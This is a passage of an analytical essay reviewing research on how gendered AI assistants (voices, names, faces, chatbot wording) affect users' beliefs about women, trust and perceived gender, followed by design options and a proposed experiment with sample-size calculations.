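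Researchers already have a suitable method for studying inferred gender. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people exchanged two rounds of messages with a language model before each choice to cooperate or defect. They knew it was a machine, and they cooperated with a model that acted fairly about as often as with humans. An experimenter could keep the offers and promises in the messages the same, vary only how masculine or feminine the writing is, and show half of the players a gender label for the model. Asking players about the model's gender only after the last round would avoid prompting them to think about it during the game. Comparing the two halves would show how much of the labels' effect wording alone can produce.

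## Whether gendered AI changes what people believe about women

People's treatment of AI labelled female or male reflects beliefs they already hold. Spillover would occur if contact with the AI changed what they believe about actual women. Some researchers write as if spillover were already known to happen. Mahmood and Huang state that making voice assistants female by default reinforces women's submissive role in society, although their experiment measured only how people reacted to the assistants. Seaborn and colleagues argue that designers reproduce negative stereotypes about women when they give a servile assistant a woman's voice and have it answer verbal abuse with silly replies.

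Designers can reproduce a stereotype by building it into a product, regardless of what users come to believe. To reinforce the stereotype, the product has to make people hold it more firmly or keep them from giving it up. Inspecting the product may be enough to show that it reproduces a stereotype, but showing that it reinforces one requires evidence about people's beliefs.

### Looking for spillover directly

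Much of the concern is about assistants in the home. Madeleine Steeds, who worked on *Is ChatGPT Gender-Neutral?*, discussed it in a 2023 seminar at University College Dublin. According to ADAPT's announcement of the talk, *Is Alexa Perpetuating Sexism?*, ordering a female voice to do undemanding household tasks evokes the image of a stereotypical housewife. The announcement adds that there was little data at the time on whether using feminine assistants is linked to stereotypical views of gender.

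A survey comparing Alexa users with everyone else could find a link between using Alexa and holding traditional views about women, but it could not show whether using Alexa caused those views. People with traditional views may be more comfortable with a female-voiced helper and so more likely to buy one. Randomly assigning people to voices would avoid this problem.

Feuer looked for stereotyping after one brief conversation with a flattering voice assistant and found no significant sign of the predicted effect. Feuer concludes that a single short interaction is unlikely to reinforce gender stereotypes, but that the concern remains open. However, the ratings of warmth and trust were about the assistant, and someone can find a female-voiced program cold without thinking less of women. Dogruel and Joeckel (2024), in *Gender stereotypes and voice assistants*, found no effect of the conversation's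 topic but signs of small effects of the assistant's voice.

Null results from small studies are weak evidence that gendered AI leaves beliefs about women unchanged. A study with 50 people in each of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.56 standard deviations, which is as large as the effect that watching ChatGPT comfort someone had on its perceived gender. A few minutes with an assistant are very unlikely to change people's beliefs about women by nearly that much, because people form those beliefs over their whole lives.

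Detecting a more plausible effect of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 1,600 people per group. Researchers could halve that number by measuring each person's beliefs before and after, if the two measurements correlated at about 0.7. They would have to ask the first questions well in advance and mix them with others, or participants might guess the purpose and try to look consistent.

An effect of that size could still matter if enough people experienced it. According to Live Science's *'The problem isn't just Siri or Alexa'*, the number of voice assistants worldwide passed 8 billion in 2024, more than one per person. But the number of devices doesn't show that the effect exists.

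### When the AI states the stereotype

There is better evidence that AI can influence people when its responses contain the stereotype. *Humanlike AI Can Strengthen Women’s Belief in Sexist Stereotypes* reports four experiments with 2,774 American adults. A chatbot's response contained the gender-math stereotype, the belief that men are better at mathematics than women. Politically conservative women thought the stereotype was more accurate when the chatbot had lifelike features.

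Liberal women and conservative men showed no such effect. The researchers speculate that a stereotype is most persuasive when it concerns a woman's own group and fits her political outlook. To test this further, they gave the chatbot a different gender stereotype in the last experiment, one that liberals are more inclined to believe. This time the lifelike features influenced liberal women, but only indirectly.

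An indirect effect here means that the features made the chatbot seem more human or trustworthy, and that women who thought of it that way believed the stereotype more. This is weaker evidence than a direct difference in belief between women who saw the lifelike chatbot and women who saw the other one, because someone who already believes a stereotype may trust a chatbot more for agreeing with her.

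The experiments also measured responses to a chatbot, which are narrower than lasting beliefs about women. A participant who rates a chatbot's claim about mathematics as fairly accurate may think no differently of her daughter's maths teacher the next day. Comparing responses to two versions of a chatbot doesn't measure how much either version changed anyone's mind.

*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) dealt with that last problem by comparing people's judgements with a baseline. Across four experiments, 782 participants formed first impressions of others with the help of character recommendations from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The researchers controlled whether the recommended traits fitted or contradicted gender stereotypes.

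Stereotypical AI recommendations made people's impressions significantly more stereotyped than the baseline, even when the AI gave no reasons. Recommendations that contradicted the stereotypes effectively reversed the baseline bias, but people adopted the stereotypical ones more readily.

An invented example shows how these last two findings can both be true. Suppose people choose the stereotypical trait 60% of the time without advice, where 50% would mean no bias. Stereotypical advice might raise this to 85%, while contrary advice might lower it to 45%. The contrary advice reverses the bias even though it has a smaller effect, 15 points compared with 25.

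GPT-3.5 spread counter-stereotypical impressions more effectively when it explained its recommendation than when it gave the recommendation alone. Explanations helped counter-stereotypical advice in particular, perhaps because people need a reason to accept an unexpected description but not a familiar one.

Allan and colleagues conclude that generative AI will amplify existing bias unless developers add safeguards. Their experiments show that it can, but the size of the effect in ordinary use also depends on how often a model gives stereotyped advice, and the researchers fixed that frequency in advance. The results also concern first impressions of particular characters, and someone who follows an AI's suggestion that one woman is gentle has not necessarily changed their opinion of women in general.

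### Writing about Jennifer and John

Liu, Lee and Bai (2026), in *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, came closer to measuring how people treat women. They asked 672 Americans to evaluate two recent graduates, Jennifer and John, for a job as a financial analyst. The researchers matched the résumés on qualifications but listed yoga and pilates as Jennifer's hobbies and a soccer league as John's.

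Participants wrote about 150 words on each candidate with a tool that offered short phrases to complete their sentences. For John, the phrases were always neutral. For Jennifer, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three kinds:

- **Neutral** phrases, such as "organized and responsible" or "a bit of a perfectionist".
- **Stereotypical** phrases about warmth, such as "social, friendly and approachable" or "hesitant to take the lead".
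- **Counter-stereotypical** phrases about competence and drive, such as "confident in financial analysis" or "takes charge too much".

Participants had to look at suggestions at least eight times but could ignore them. They accepted 73% of the suggestions about Jennifer, which supplied 39% of the words in their evaluations of her. Compared with neutral phrases, counter-stereotypical phrases added three words about competence per hundred words of text, and stereotypical phrases added three about warmth.

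The table shows some of the later judgements. Participants chose one candidate to hire and one they would enjoy working with, and proposed a salary for each.

| Phrases about Jennifer | Would hire Jennifer | Would rather work with Jennifer | Jennifer's average salary | John's average salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.5% | about 67% | $64,132 | $65,116 |
| Stereotypical | 39.7% | about 71% | $64,174 | $64,845 |
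| Counter-stereotypical | 44.6% | about 57% | $64,446 | $64,802 |

Liu and colleagues say the counter-stereotypical phrases eliminated the salary gap, but their evidence doesn't establish this. The gap was $984 with neutral phrases, which was statistically significant, and $356 with counter-stereotypical ones, which was not. The difference between the two gaps is $628, with a standard error of about $450 based on the paper's averages and test statistics, so it could easily be due to chance.

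Half of the narrowing came from John, whose average offer was $314 lower than with neutral phrases, even though the suggestions about him were the same. The gap was also smaller with stereotypical phrases, at $671, than with neutral ones. If describing Jennifer as warm made people think she was worth less, one would expect the gap to be larger.

The hiring result is also uncertain. The three percentages did not differ significantly, but with about 220 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 13 percentage points or more. An increase from 41.5% to 44.6% would matter to real applicants, but the study was too small to show whether this one was due to chance.

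Effects on Jennifer's perceived warmth were clearer. On a seven-point scale from John to Jennifer, counter-stereotypical phrases moved the average warmth rating 0.39 points towards John, or roughly 0.3 standard deviations. Their effects on perceived competence were weaker and not significant compared with neutral phrases. More people trusted Jennifer to lead a difficult project after counter-stereotypical phrases (98) than after stereotypical ones (75), but the difference from the neutral group was not reliable.

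Fewer participants wanted to work with the more assertive Jennifer. Liu and colleagues see this as a possible sign of *backlash*, the penalty women face for behaving in ways that people expect of men. But the suggestions also included criticisms, such as "less approachable in group settings" and "less attuned to others' needs", that would make anyone sound less pleasant to work with. The researchers would have needed to offer the same phrases about John to show that the penalty depended on gender.

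The experiment took about 20 minutes on average, and participants made all of these judgements in the same session. They could see their own evaluations while they rated the candidates' traits. Some of the effect may therefore come from people rereading their evaluations and answering consistently, and it could disappear once they no longer had the evaluations in front of them. The study provides no evidence of what participants thought of Jennifer a week later, or of how they would judge another female applicant.

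### What an assistant says about women and how it talks

In all of these experiments, the AI stated a stereotype or its opposite. An assistant that apologises for a mistake makes no claim about women, so its manner can change a user's beliefs about them only if the user sees the assistant as female and treats its manner as typical of women rather than of customer service software.

It is already hard to get people to generalise from one woman to women as a group. Liu and colleagues point out that meeting a successful woman changes people's beliefs about women only if they think others could do the same. If they attribute her success to individual brilliance, they keep the stereotype. It should be even easier to attribute an assistant's apologies to its programming.

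Few users see chatbots as female, which would dilute any effect of a chatbot's style on beliefs about women, as it would any effect on cooperation. Suppose a stereotyped statement shifts readers' beliefs by 0.3 standard deviations. A study could detect that shift with about 175 people in each of two groups. In Enock and Margetts's British survey, 15.7% of regular users saw chatbots as more female than male. If an apologetic style shifted beliefs by the same amount, but only among that share of users, a study would need about 7,000 people per group to detect the effect.

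The direction of the effect is also harder to predict. A claim that women are bad at mathematics can hardly improve anyone's opinion of women's mathematical ability. But a feminine assistant that apologises and then finds the bug is both deferential and good at programming. Users might come to associate women more with deference, programming less with men, or both.

The résumé experiment may also have worked because participants put the descriptions of Jennifer into their own evaluations. Liu and colleagues cite research on the "saying-is-believing" effect, in which people who argue for a position come to agree with it more. An assistant's tone cannot work this way, because someone who reads an apologetic answer hasn't argued for anything.

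An AI can spread stereotypes through what it writes, even if people don't perceive it as gendered. Liu and colleagues cite findings that language models attribute less agency to women and write weaker reference letters for female applicants. A company could remove every apology and any feminine voice from its assistant and still have these problems. For anyone mainly concerned with what people believe about women, there is better evidence for changing how the model describes women than for changing its conversational style.

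In the experiments with lifelike chatbots, the lifelike features made some women more willing to believe the stereotype about mathematics, though they did not create it. These results suggest that perceived gender could have a similar effect where it changes an assistant's credibility. Videira and DeAndrea found that very feminine assistants were the most credible on feminine tasks, so people might be more inclined to believe such an assistant when it says that mothers are naturally better with babies. Researchers could test this by putting the same sentence into a feminine and a masculine conversation and asking people how much they agree with it.

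### Whether a demeaning portrayal is already a harm

Many critics of gendered assistants base their case on the products themselves. The University of Waterloo's *Is Alexa sexist?* describes Lai-Tze Fan's analysis of hundreds of Alexa's skills, the tasks people can ask it to do by voice. Fan concluded that Amazon had built expectations about women's work and behaviour into them. In Live Science, the law scholar Ramona Vijeyarasa contrasts female-voiced assistants with Watson for Oncology, a male-voiced IBM system that helped doctors process medical data. Vijeyarasa sums up the message as "women serve and men instruct".

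Neither argument depends on evidence that any user became more sexist. If a town council put up a sign advising women to leave technical questions to their husbands, women in the town would have good grounds to object even if a survey found that nobody's opinions had changed. The council would have publicly treated them as inferiors, which injures their standing whatever their neighbours think.

A test that looks only for changes in belief can also miss harm. If everyone in the town were already convinced that women can't understand technical matters, the sign could not make their beliefs any worse, so the test would find no harm in the place where women's position was worst. It would also miss the effect of a sign that sustained existing beliefs. Experiments on assistants face a version of this problem, because participants in every group have seen similar portrayals all their lives.

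On this view, a demeaning product is still objectionable even if studies find no spillover. The decisive evidence is about what the product portrays, and it is much stronger for some assistants than for others. Amazon openly presented Alexa as female, but most people say a text chatbot has no gender when they have that option. If they don't see the chatbot as a woman, it is hard to argue that its apologies portray women as submissive.

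Text chatbots may be open to a different complaint. Some people picture a man by default when they think of a knowledgeable machine, and Wong and Kim found that ChatGPT seemed more female when it comforted someone. Leaving women out of people's idea of expertise could count as a form of erasure. But the company behind a chatbot didn't create that idea, and it is less clearly responsible for what readers imagine than Amazon is for a voice it chose.

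Critics also need a way to decide what is demeaning, since many people may not share their interpretation. Ross, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice*, addressed this by playing sexualised AI voices from a popular commercial platform to a diverse group of listeners. The listeners reacted differently to male- and female-coded voices. The researchers conclude that the voices reinforce social biases by conforming to a clichéd idea of what makes a voice attractive. The reactions are useful evidence of how people hear the portrayal, but they don't show whether it changes what people believe about women.

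### The case for requiring a measured effect

The opposing view is that harming someone means making that person worse off, so a critic should be able to say who has lost something and what they have lost. Otherwise the charge depends on the critic's taste, since the same apology can sound servile to one person and polite to another. Calling an apologetic assistant an insult to women also assumes that apologising is women's behaviour, which is the stereotype in question.

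The best reason to measure how gendered AI affects beliefs about women is that a portrayal can have the opposite effect from the one a critic expects. A female-voiced assistant may present women as servants, but it also answers questions about physics and tax law, usually correctly. Giving it a man's voice would remove the image of a female expert along with that of a female servant. Liu and colleagues cite research which found that an hour with a female role model made girls in their last year of school 30% more likely to enrol in an advanced science or technology course. An assistant is not a role model in the same sense and may have no such influence. But we cannot tell from its voice and wording alone whether its effect on beliefs is good, bad or nil.

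Under Chien and Danks's definition, a woman's own distress would count as a harm, whether or not the audience's beliefs change. She may feel belittled when her family shouts orders at a machine with a woman's voice, even if they respect her as much as before. Researchers could measure this by asking women in such households how they feel, without needing to find any spillover.

There is a fair case against stereotyped content, because experiments have shown that it can affect what people accept as accurate and their first impressions of others, at least for a short time. The case against a gendered manner is unproven, because there is little direct evidence and much of it concerns the assistant rather than women. But it is also premature to call a gendered manner harmless, because any effects are most likely small, and the studies could not have detected small effects.

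Part of this disagreement is about the word "harm". Philosophers distinguish between harming people and wronging them. If you secretly read a friend's diary, you wrong your friend even if you tell nobody and nothing comes of it. Someone who wants evidence of measured effects can therefore accept that a company wronged women by designing a female servant that laughed off abuse, but deny that anyone has shown it harmed them.

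The distinction affects what would have to be proved in law. Vijeyarasa wants legal duties for companies and penalties for those that break them. A rule against demeaning designs could rest on the wrong alone, so a regulator would need to examine only the product and how people perceive it. But a woman who sued for damages because an assistant had made her colleagues take her less seriously would have to prove that effect, and the experiments so far would give her little evidence of it.

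## From female voices to neutral chatbots: what designers have tried

Designers have to give an assistant some name, voice and manner, whatever one concludes about harm to women. Since 2011, companies have moved from default female voices to voices that users choose, voices meant to sound like neither sex, and text chatbots with no stated gender. Most of the evidence on how well these designs work comes from researchers outside these companies.

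### UNESCO's criticism of female defaults

Siri had a female voice by default in the United States from its launch in 2011 until 2021, according to Fortune (2021). Amazon gave Alexa a woman's name and voice. In 2019 UNESCO criticised both products in *I'd Blush If I Could*, which takes its title from Siri's standard reply to insults.

UN News' *Are robots sexist?* reports that UNESCO blamed the lack of women in technical teams. Women made up 12% of AI researchers and 6% of software developers. This explanation is incomplete, because Amazon said it chose Alexa's voice after customers preferred it in tests. A team with as many women as men could have run the same tests and made the same choice. But it might well have objected to Siri's coy reply to insults, which had nothing to do with customers' voice preferences.

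ITEdgeNews' *New recommendations to improve gender equality in digital professions* lists UNESCO's six recommendations. Companies and governments should:

- stop making assistants female by default
- find out whether a neutral "machine gender" is feasible
- program assistants to discourage insults
- make it easy to switch assistants
- require assistants to identify themselves as non-human at the start
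- train more women and girls in advanced technical skills

These recommendations are largely independent. A company could give its assistant a man's voice and keep the meek reply to insults, or keep the woman's voice and write a firmer reply. For text chatbots, which have no voice to change, the recommendation about insults is more relevant than the one about default voices.

### Letting users choose a voice

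In April 2021, Apple removed Siri's default voice, so people had to pick one when they set up a device (Apple, 2021). Users of American English chose between two male and two female voices, according to The Conversation. Apple described the change as part of its commitment to diversity and inclusion. In 2022, the company added a gender-ambiguous voice in English.

Apple has since let users adjust the voice itself. A test version of iOS 27 has sliders for Siri's pace and expressivity (Agarwal, 2026, *Apple finally lets you make Siri sound like you want*), though the more customisable voice needs the latest hardware (Godwin, 2026, *How to change Siri's voice*). Expressivity may itself be a gender cue, since people associate emotional expression with women. Turning it down might make the same voice seem more masculine.

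Requiring users to choose a voice is more effective than adding an option to a menu, because most people leave the settings alone, as Enock and Margetts found with British chatbot users. But if four in five users picked a female voice, most homes with Siri would still have a female-voiced assistant, although Apple would no longer have made that decision for them.

### What companies call an assistant and what users call it

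Companies also try to control pronouns. Apple tells its writers never to call Siri "she" or "her", but to repeat the name or occasionally use "it". Apple's *Editorial guidelines* for outside developers also rule out "him".

Amazon and Google took a similar position in 2021, according to *Alexa, Google, Siri*. Amazon's branding guidelines described Alexa as an artificial intelligence without a body or a gender identity, and Google advised developers not to gender its Assistant. By April 2021 Alexa no longer described itself as "female in character" and gave the scripted answer that an AI has no gender, but it still came only with a female voice.

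Users mostly ignored this. *Alexa, Google, Siri* used software to find the pronouns that referred to each assistant in 39,123 reviews and forum posts collected in March 2021. The table gives shares of all such pronouns in Reddit posts.

| Assistant | Name | "She" or "her" | "He" or "him" | "It" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siri | a woman's | 81% | 6% | 11% |
| Alexa | a woman's | 75% | less than 1% | 20% |
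| Google Assistant | not a person's | 11% | 4% | 80% |

All three assistants had a female voice by default in American English, so the voice alone can't explain the difference. The most likely reason is the name. In reviews on Google's app store, "she" and "her" were more common for Google Assistant (37%) than on Reddit, but still far less common than for Alexa (77%). The paper's statement that people used gendered pronouns for Google Assistant just under half of the time is true only of those reviews. On Reddit, people used them about 15% of the time.

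The assistants' scripted personalities seem to have mattered less. Two researchers judged each assistant's answers to 100 personal questions, such as whether it had children. They found 47% of Google Assistant's answers human-like, compared with 22% of Alexa's and 12% of Siri's, partly because Siri failed to answer most of the questions. Yet Google Assistant was the one people most often called "it".

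These posts date from before Apple removed Siri's default voice. Repeating the count with newer posts would help show whether letting users choose a voice changed how people talk about Siri.

If names matter this much, ChatGPT's technical name should help it seem neutral. Text chatbots generally don't have gendered names, but Anthropic's Claude is a partial exception because Claude is a person's name, more often a man's. A neutral text chatbot can also acquire a gender when it speaks, as ChatGPT did with its Ember voice.

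### Voices between male and female

Designers of gender-ambiguous voices mainly adjust the *fundamental frequency*, which people hear as pitch, and the *formants*, which are resonances of the vocal tract. According to Mooshammer and Etzrodt, men typically speak at 100 to 120 hertz and women at 200 to 220, while voices at about 145 to 165 hertz can sound ambiguous. Women's formants are 15% to 20% higher than men's because their vocal tracts are shorter on average.

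These figures may explain why the "ambiguous" voice in Mahmood and Huang's shopping experiment still sounded fairly masculine. Their two-semitone change raises the pitch by only about 12%, which would take a typical man's voice from 110 hertz to 123. Reaching 155 hertz would take about six semitones, and the formants would have to change too.

The best-known gender-ambiguous voice is Q, which Copenhagen Pride and several partners created as an alternative to female-voiced assistants. Two of its producers reported that, of about 4,500 listeners, half rated the voice as ambiguous, a quarter as male and a quarter as female.

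#### Kim on airplanes, penguins and love

Mooshammer and Etzrodt tested a gender-ambiguous voice on 343 German speakers in 2020. They made male, female and ambiguous versions of one synthetic voice by adjusting its pitch and formants. Each participant heard one version, called "Kim", a unisex name in Germany. Kim read a fact about airplanes, penguins or love, which the researchers had chosen as masculine, neutral and feminine topics. Participants then rated the gender of the voice and of the topic from 1 (male) to 5 (female).

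Of the 113 people who heard the ambiguous voice, only 20% chose the midpoint, while 46% leaned male and 34% leaned female. Most of those who leaned either way chose the milder answer. About 90% of those who heard the male or female voice chose the end of the scale.

Four in five people heard a gender in the ambiguous voice, although its average rating of 2.82 was close to the midpoint of 3. A designer who saw only the average might wrongly conclude that people heard the voice as neutral. The slight lean towards male could easily be due to chance. The other 20% chose the midpoint, which combined "neither" with "I cannot judge", so some of them may have been unsure.

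Changing the topic had no significant effect on how people heard the ambiguous voice, but with about 38 people per topic, the experiment was likely to detect only differences of roughly 0.65 standard deviations or more. People who thought of the topic as feminine tended to hear the voice as more female. Mooshammer and Etzrodt interpret this as an indirect effect of the topic, but hearing a voice as female could also make its topic seem feminine.

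People rated the ambiguous voice lower than the female voice on *instrumental* traits, which relate to getting things done (2.97 against 3.25 out of 5). The male voice scored 3.21, about the same as the female one, so the stereotype of men as more capable did not appear in these ratings. Unfamiliarity may have counted against the ambiguous voice. *The design of neutrality* (Reina, Guidi and Parlangeli, 2026) describes work by Danielescu and colleagues suggesting that mainstream users might at first find non-binary voices "strange" or "unintelligent".

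Danielescu and colleagues developed a voice called Sam with the help of non-binary and transgender people. Non-binary users were much more likely than others to prefer a non-binary voice. Some people may therefore value an ambiguous voice because it represents them, which is a different aim from sounding genderless. If half of its listeners hear a voice as male or female, it may fail as a neutral voice but still please the people who helped design it.

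### Neutral faces

Reina and colleagues tested whether a neutral face is the best choice of assistant avatar for non-binary users. They recruited 120 men, 119 women and 120 non-binary people from the United States, Britain and Ireland, and told them that they were developing a virtual assistant. Each participant saw nine computer-generated faces without hair, clothes or make-up. Three looked masculine, three feminine and three neutral.

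Participants rated how likeable, attractive, and capable of leadership and compassion each face seemed. They also rated their trust in the assistant and their willingness to interact with it. Non-binary participants gave every type of face lower ratings. Their willingness to interact averaged 2.77 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.20 for women and 4.52 for men. The faces' gender made no significant difference.

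Reina and colleagues conclude that neutral designs may be detrimental and recommend gender-diverse, customisable avatars. The first conclusion goes too far, since non-binary participants also disliked the masculine and feminine faces and may have disliked all bald, cropped, computer-generated heads. The recommendation for more expressive avatars is reasonable but untested, because all nine faces were plain.

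The evidence that a face's gender didn't matter is also weak. The researchers calculated that 360 participants would be enough to detect a small difference between groups in how they responded to each type of face. But they used only three faces of each type, and adding participants can't make up for too few faces. If one of the three feminine faces happened to look unfriendly, it would still affect the results however many people saw it.

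Non-binary participants also scored much lower on questionnaires about prejudice towards women and men. When Reina and colleagues took these scores into account, the gap between the groups shrank, and it was no longer significant for leadership, compassion and likeability. They suggest that non-binary participants were rejecting gender stereotypes. However, people who expressed more hostility towards men generally rated the faces higher, which is odd if the questionnaires measured only prejudice. The researchers acknowledge that some people may tend to give positive answers to everything.

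### The case for a gendered assistant

Giving a product a gender can make people fonder of it. Staloch (2022), in *New psychology research finds people feel more attached to gendered technology*, describes research by Ashley Martin and Malia Mason, who analysed 9,767 Amazon reviews of robot vacuum cleaners. Reviewers who called their vacuum "he" or "she" expressed more attachment to it. Martin and Mason then ran four studies with 1,013 Americans, who saw gendered products as more human-like and felt more attached to them.

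The reviews can't show whether gender caused the attachment, because someone who already loves a vacuum cleaner may start calling it "she". One of the later studies avoided this problem because the researchers chose whether to present a new car as female, male or genderless. But according to Staloch, that study measured how human the car seemed and whether people stereotyped it, so it is better evidence about those effects than about attachment.

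Gendered products also led people to think more stereotypically. Martin and Mason argue that the companies selling the products get most of the benefit, while the harm falls on society as a whole. Users may also benefit if they enjoy the product more. But users who are attached to an assistant that gives advice may be slower to question a wrong answer, a risk that doesn't arise with a vacuum cleaner.

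Another argument is that people more readily accept a machine whose gender suits its job. Reina and colleagues cite a study of 198 people in Singapore who felt more comfortable with a masculine-looking security robot and a feminine-looking cleaning robot. Comfort isn't the same as trust, though, and they also cite Bryant and colleagues' warning that matching a robot's gender to its role doesn't necessarily increase trust and may entrench the stereotype. Another study in their review found that people who worked as nurses or counsellors relied less on gendered expectations about robots in such roles. A hospital that chose a feminine robot to suit public expectations might therefore do little to make its own nurses more accepting of it.

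### Four options compared

A designer who wants to avoid the old female default has four main options.

| Option | Main gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral design | the company portrays neither sex as the helper | users may assume a gender anyway, often male |
| User choice | people get the voice or manner they prefer | their choices may follow stereotypes |
| Counter-stereotypical design | presents, for example, a woman as the engineer | users may doubt correct advice |
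| Style matched to the task | meets users' expectations | repeats the stereotype in each conversation |

Designers can give a chatbot neutral pronouns and a neutral name, such as "Assistant", without making its answers less useful. Going further can have drawbacks. Reina and colleagues cite McDonnell and Baxter's warning that neutral chatbots may seem professional and unbiased but also impersonal. A designer who removes every hedge to keep a chatbot from sounding feminine may also hide doubts that the user needs to know about. Imperfect neutrality is still worthwhile, since it reduced stereotyping in Duan, McNeese and Li's experiments.

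**User choice** accommodates different preferences, such as those of non-binary users who would like a voice that represents them. It works best without a default, as in Siri's set-up. For a text chatbot, styles such as "brief" or "encouraging" would be better options than male or female personas, because users could then get short answers without choosing a male persona.

**Counter-stereotypical design**, which gives an assistant a task that doesn't fit its gender stereotype, reduced credibility only for the very feminine assistants in Videira and DeAndrea's study. Users should therefore accept a gentle, male-voiced childcare assistant more easily than a very feminine car mechanic. But the childcare assistant would add another male adviser without presenting women as technical experts.

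A robot that openly argues against a stereotype may face more resistance. Reina and colleagues describe an experiment by Galatolo and colleagues in which 400 people watched male- or female-looking robots discuss either women's under-representation in science and engineering or men's low use of parental leave. People generally found the male robots more credible. The female robots were judged less credible, especially by men, when they challenged stereotypes about women. An assistant that gives good engineering advice without arguing about gender may avoid some of this reaction.

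**Matching style to the task** is the hardest option to defend if it means sounding masculine about code and feminine about babies. This repeats a stereotype to the user, and any gain in credibility has nothing to do with accuracy. But tone should vary with what the person needs. Someone whose server has just deleted a year's work may want sympathy, while a parent measuring out medicine wants a short, exact answer. A designer can check for stereotyping by comparing the assistant's replies to equally upset users who ask about different subjects. If it comforts only the parents, its style is following the stereotype.

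For a general text chatbot, the best starting point is probably a name that isn't a person's, "it" as the pronoun, a tone that depends on the user's situation, and settings that let users change these defaults. The evidence for this combination is indirect, because the studies tested its parts on different products, so a company would need to test it on its own assistant.

### A test that designers can run

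The test should change one cue and keep the facts the same. An apology is a good cue to start with, because a designer can add "Sorry about the trouble!" to an answer without changing the advice. Hedges are harder to test because they also change how certain the answer is.

The first stage tests whether the cue changes perceived gender:

1. Write answers to several questions about a stereotypically masculine task, such as car repair, and a stereotypically feminine one, such as infant care. Using several questions prevents one odd answer from determining the result.
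2. Make two versions of every answer, with and without the apology. Ask a few people how certain each version sounds, and rewrite any pair that differs.
3. Randomly assign participants to one version, then ask how masculine or feminine the assistant seems. Give half of them a scale with a neutral answer, to see how many people call the assistant gendered, and half a scale without one, to detect a slight lean.

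The number of participants depends on the effect size, *d*. For 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting the effect, in a two-sided test at the 5% level, comparing one group's average with the midpoint of a scale takes about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² = 7.85 ÷ d²

people. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Comparing two groups takes twice as many people *in each group*, because both averages are uncertain. The table uses three effect sizes from Wong and Kim's studies of ChatGPT.

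| Comparison | Effect size | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| One version against the midpoint, no neutral answer | 0.42 | about 45 |
| One version against the midpoint, neutral answer offered | 0.17 | about 270 |
| Two versions against each other | 0.56 | about 50 per group |

The last figure is optimistic for a single cue, because Wong and Kim changed the task and the wording together. If an apology has half that effect, the test needs four times as many people, about 200 per group.

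The second stage measures how the cue affects trust, perceived expertise and behaviour. New participants answer each question themselves, see the assistant's answer, and then give a final answer. The assistant should be wrong on some questions of each type. The designer records how often people accept its right and wrong answers, asks them to rate its trustworthiness and knowledge, and afterwards tells them which answers were wrong. Any question about gender should come last.

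This stage needs more people. Suppose participants accept 50% of wrong answers from the plain version and 40% from the apologetic one. If each person sees one wrong answer, detecting the difference takes about 385 people per group. Showing each person several wrong answers would reduce that number, though not in proportion, because some people accept almost everything. If different people do each task, showing that the apology matters for car repair but not for infant care would take about twice as many people in each group.

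The designer should compare the results for right and wrong answers before choosing a version. Suppose the apology also reduces acceptance of right answers, from 90% to 80%, and the assistant is right nine times out of ten. Out of 100 answers, people would accept one fewer wrong answer and nine fewer right ones. The plain version would be better unless accepting a wrong answer did more than nine times as much damage as rejecting a right one.
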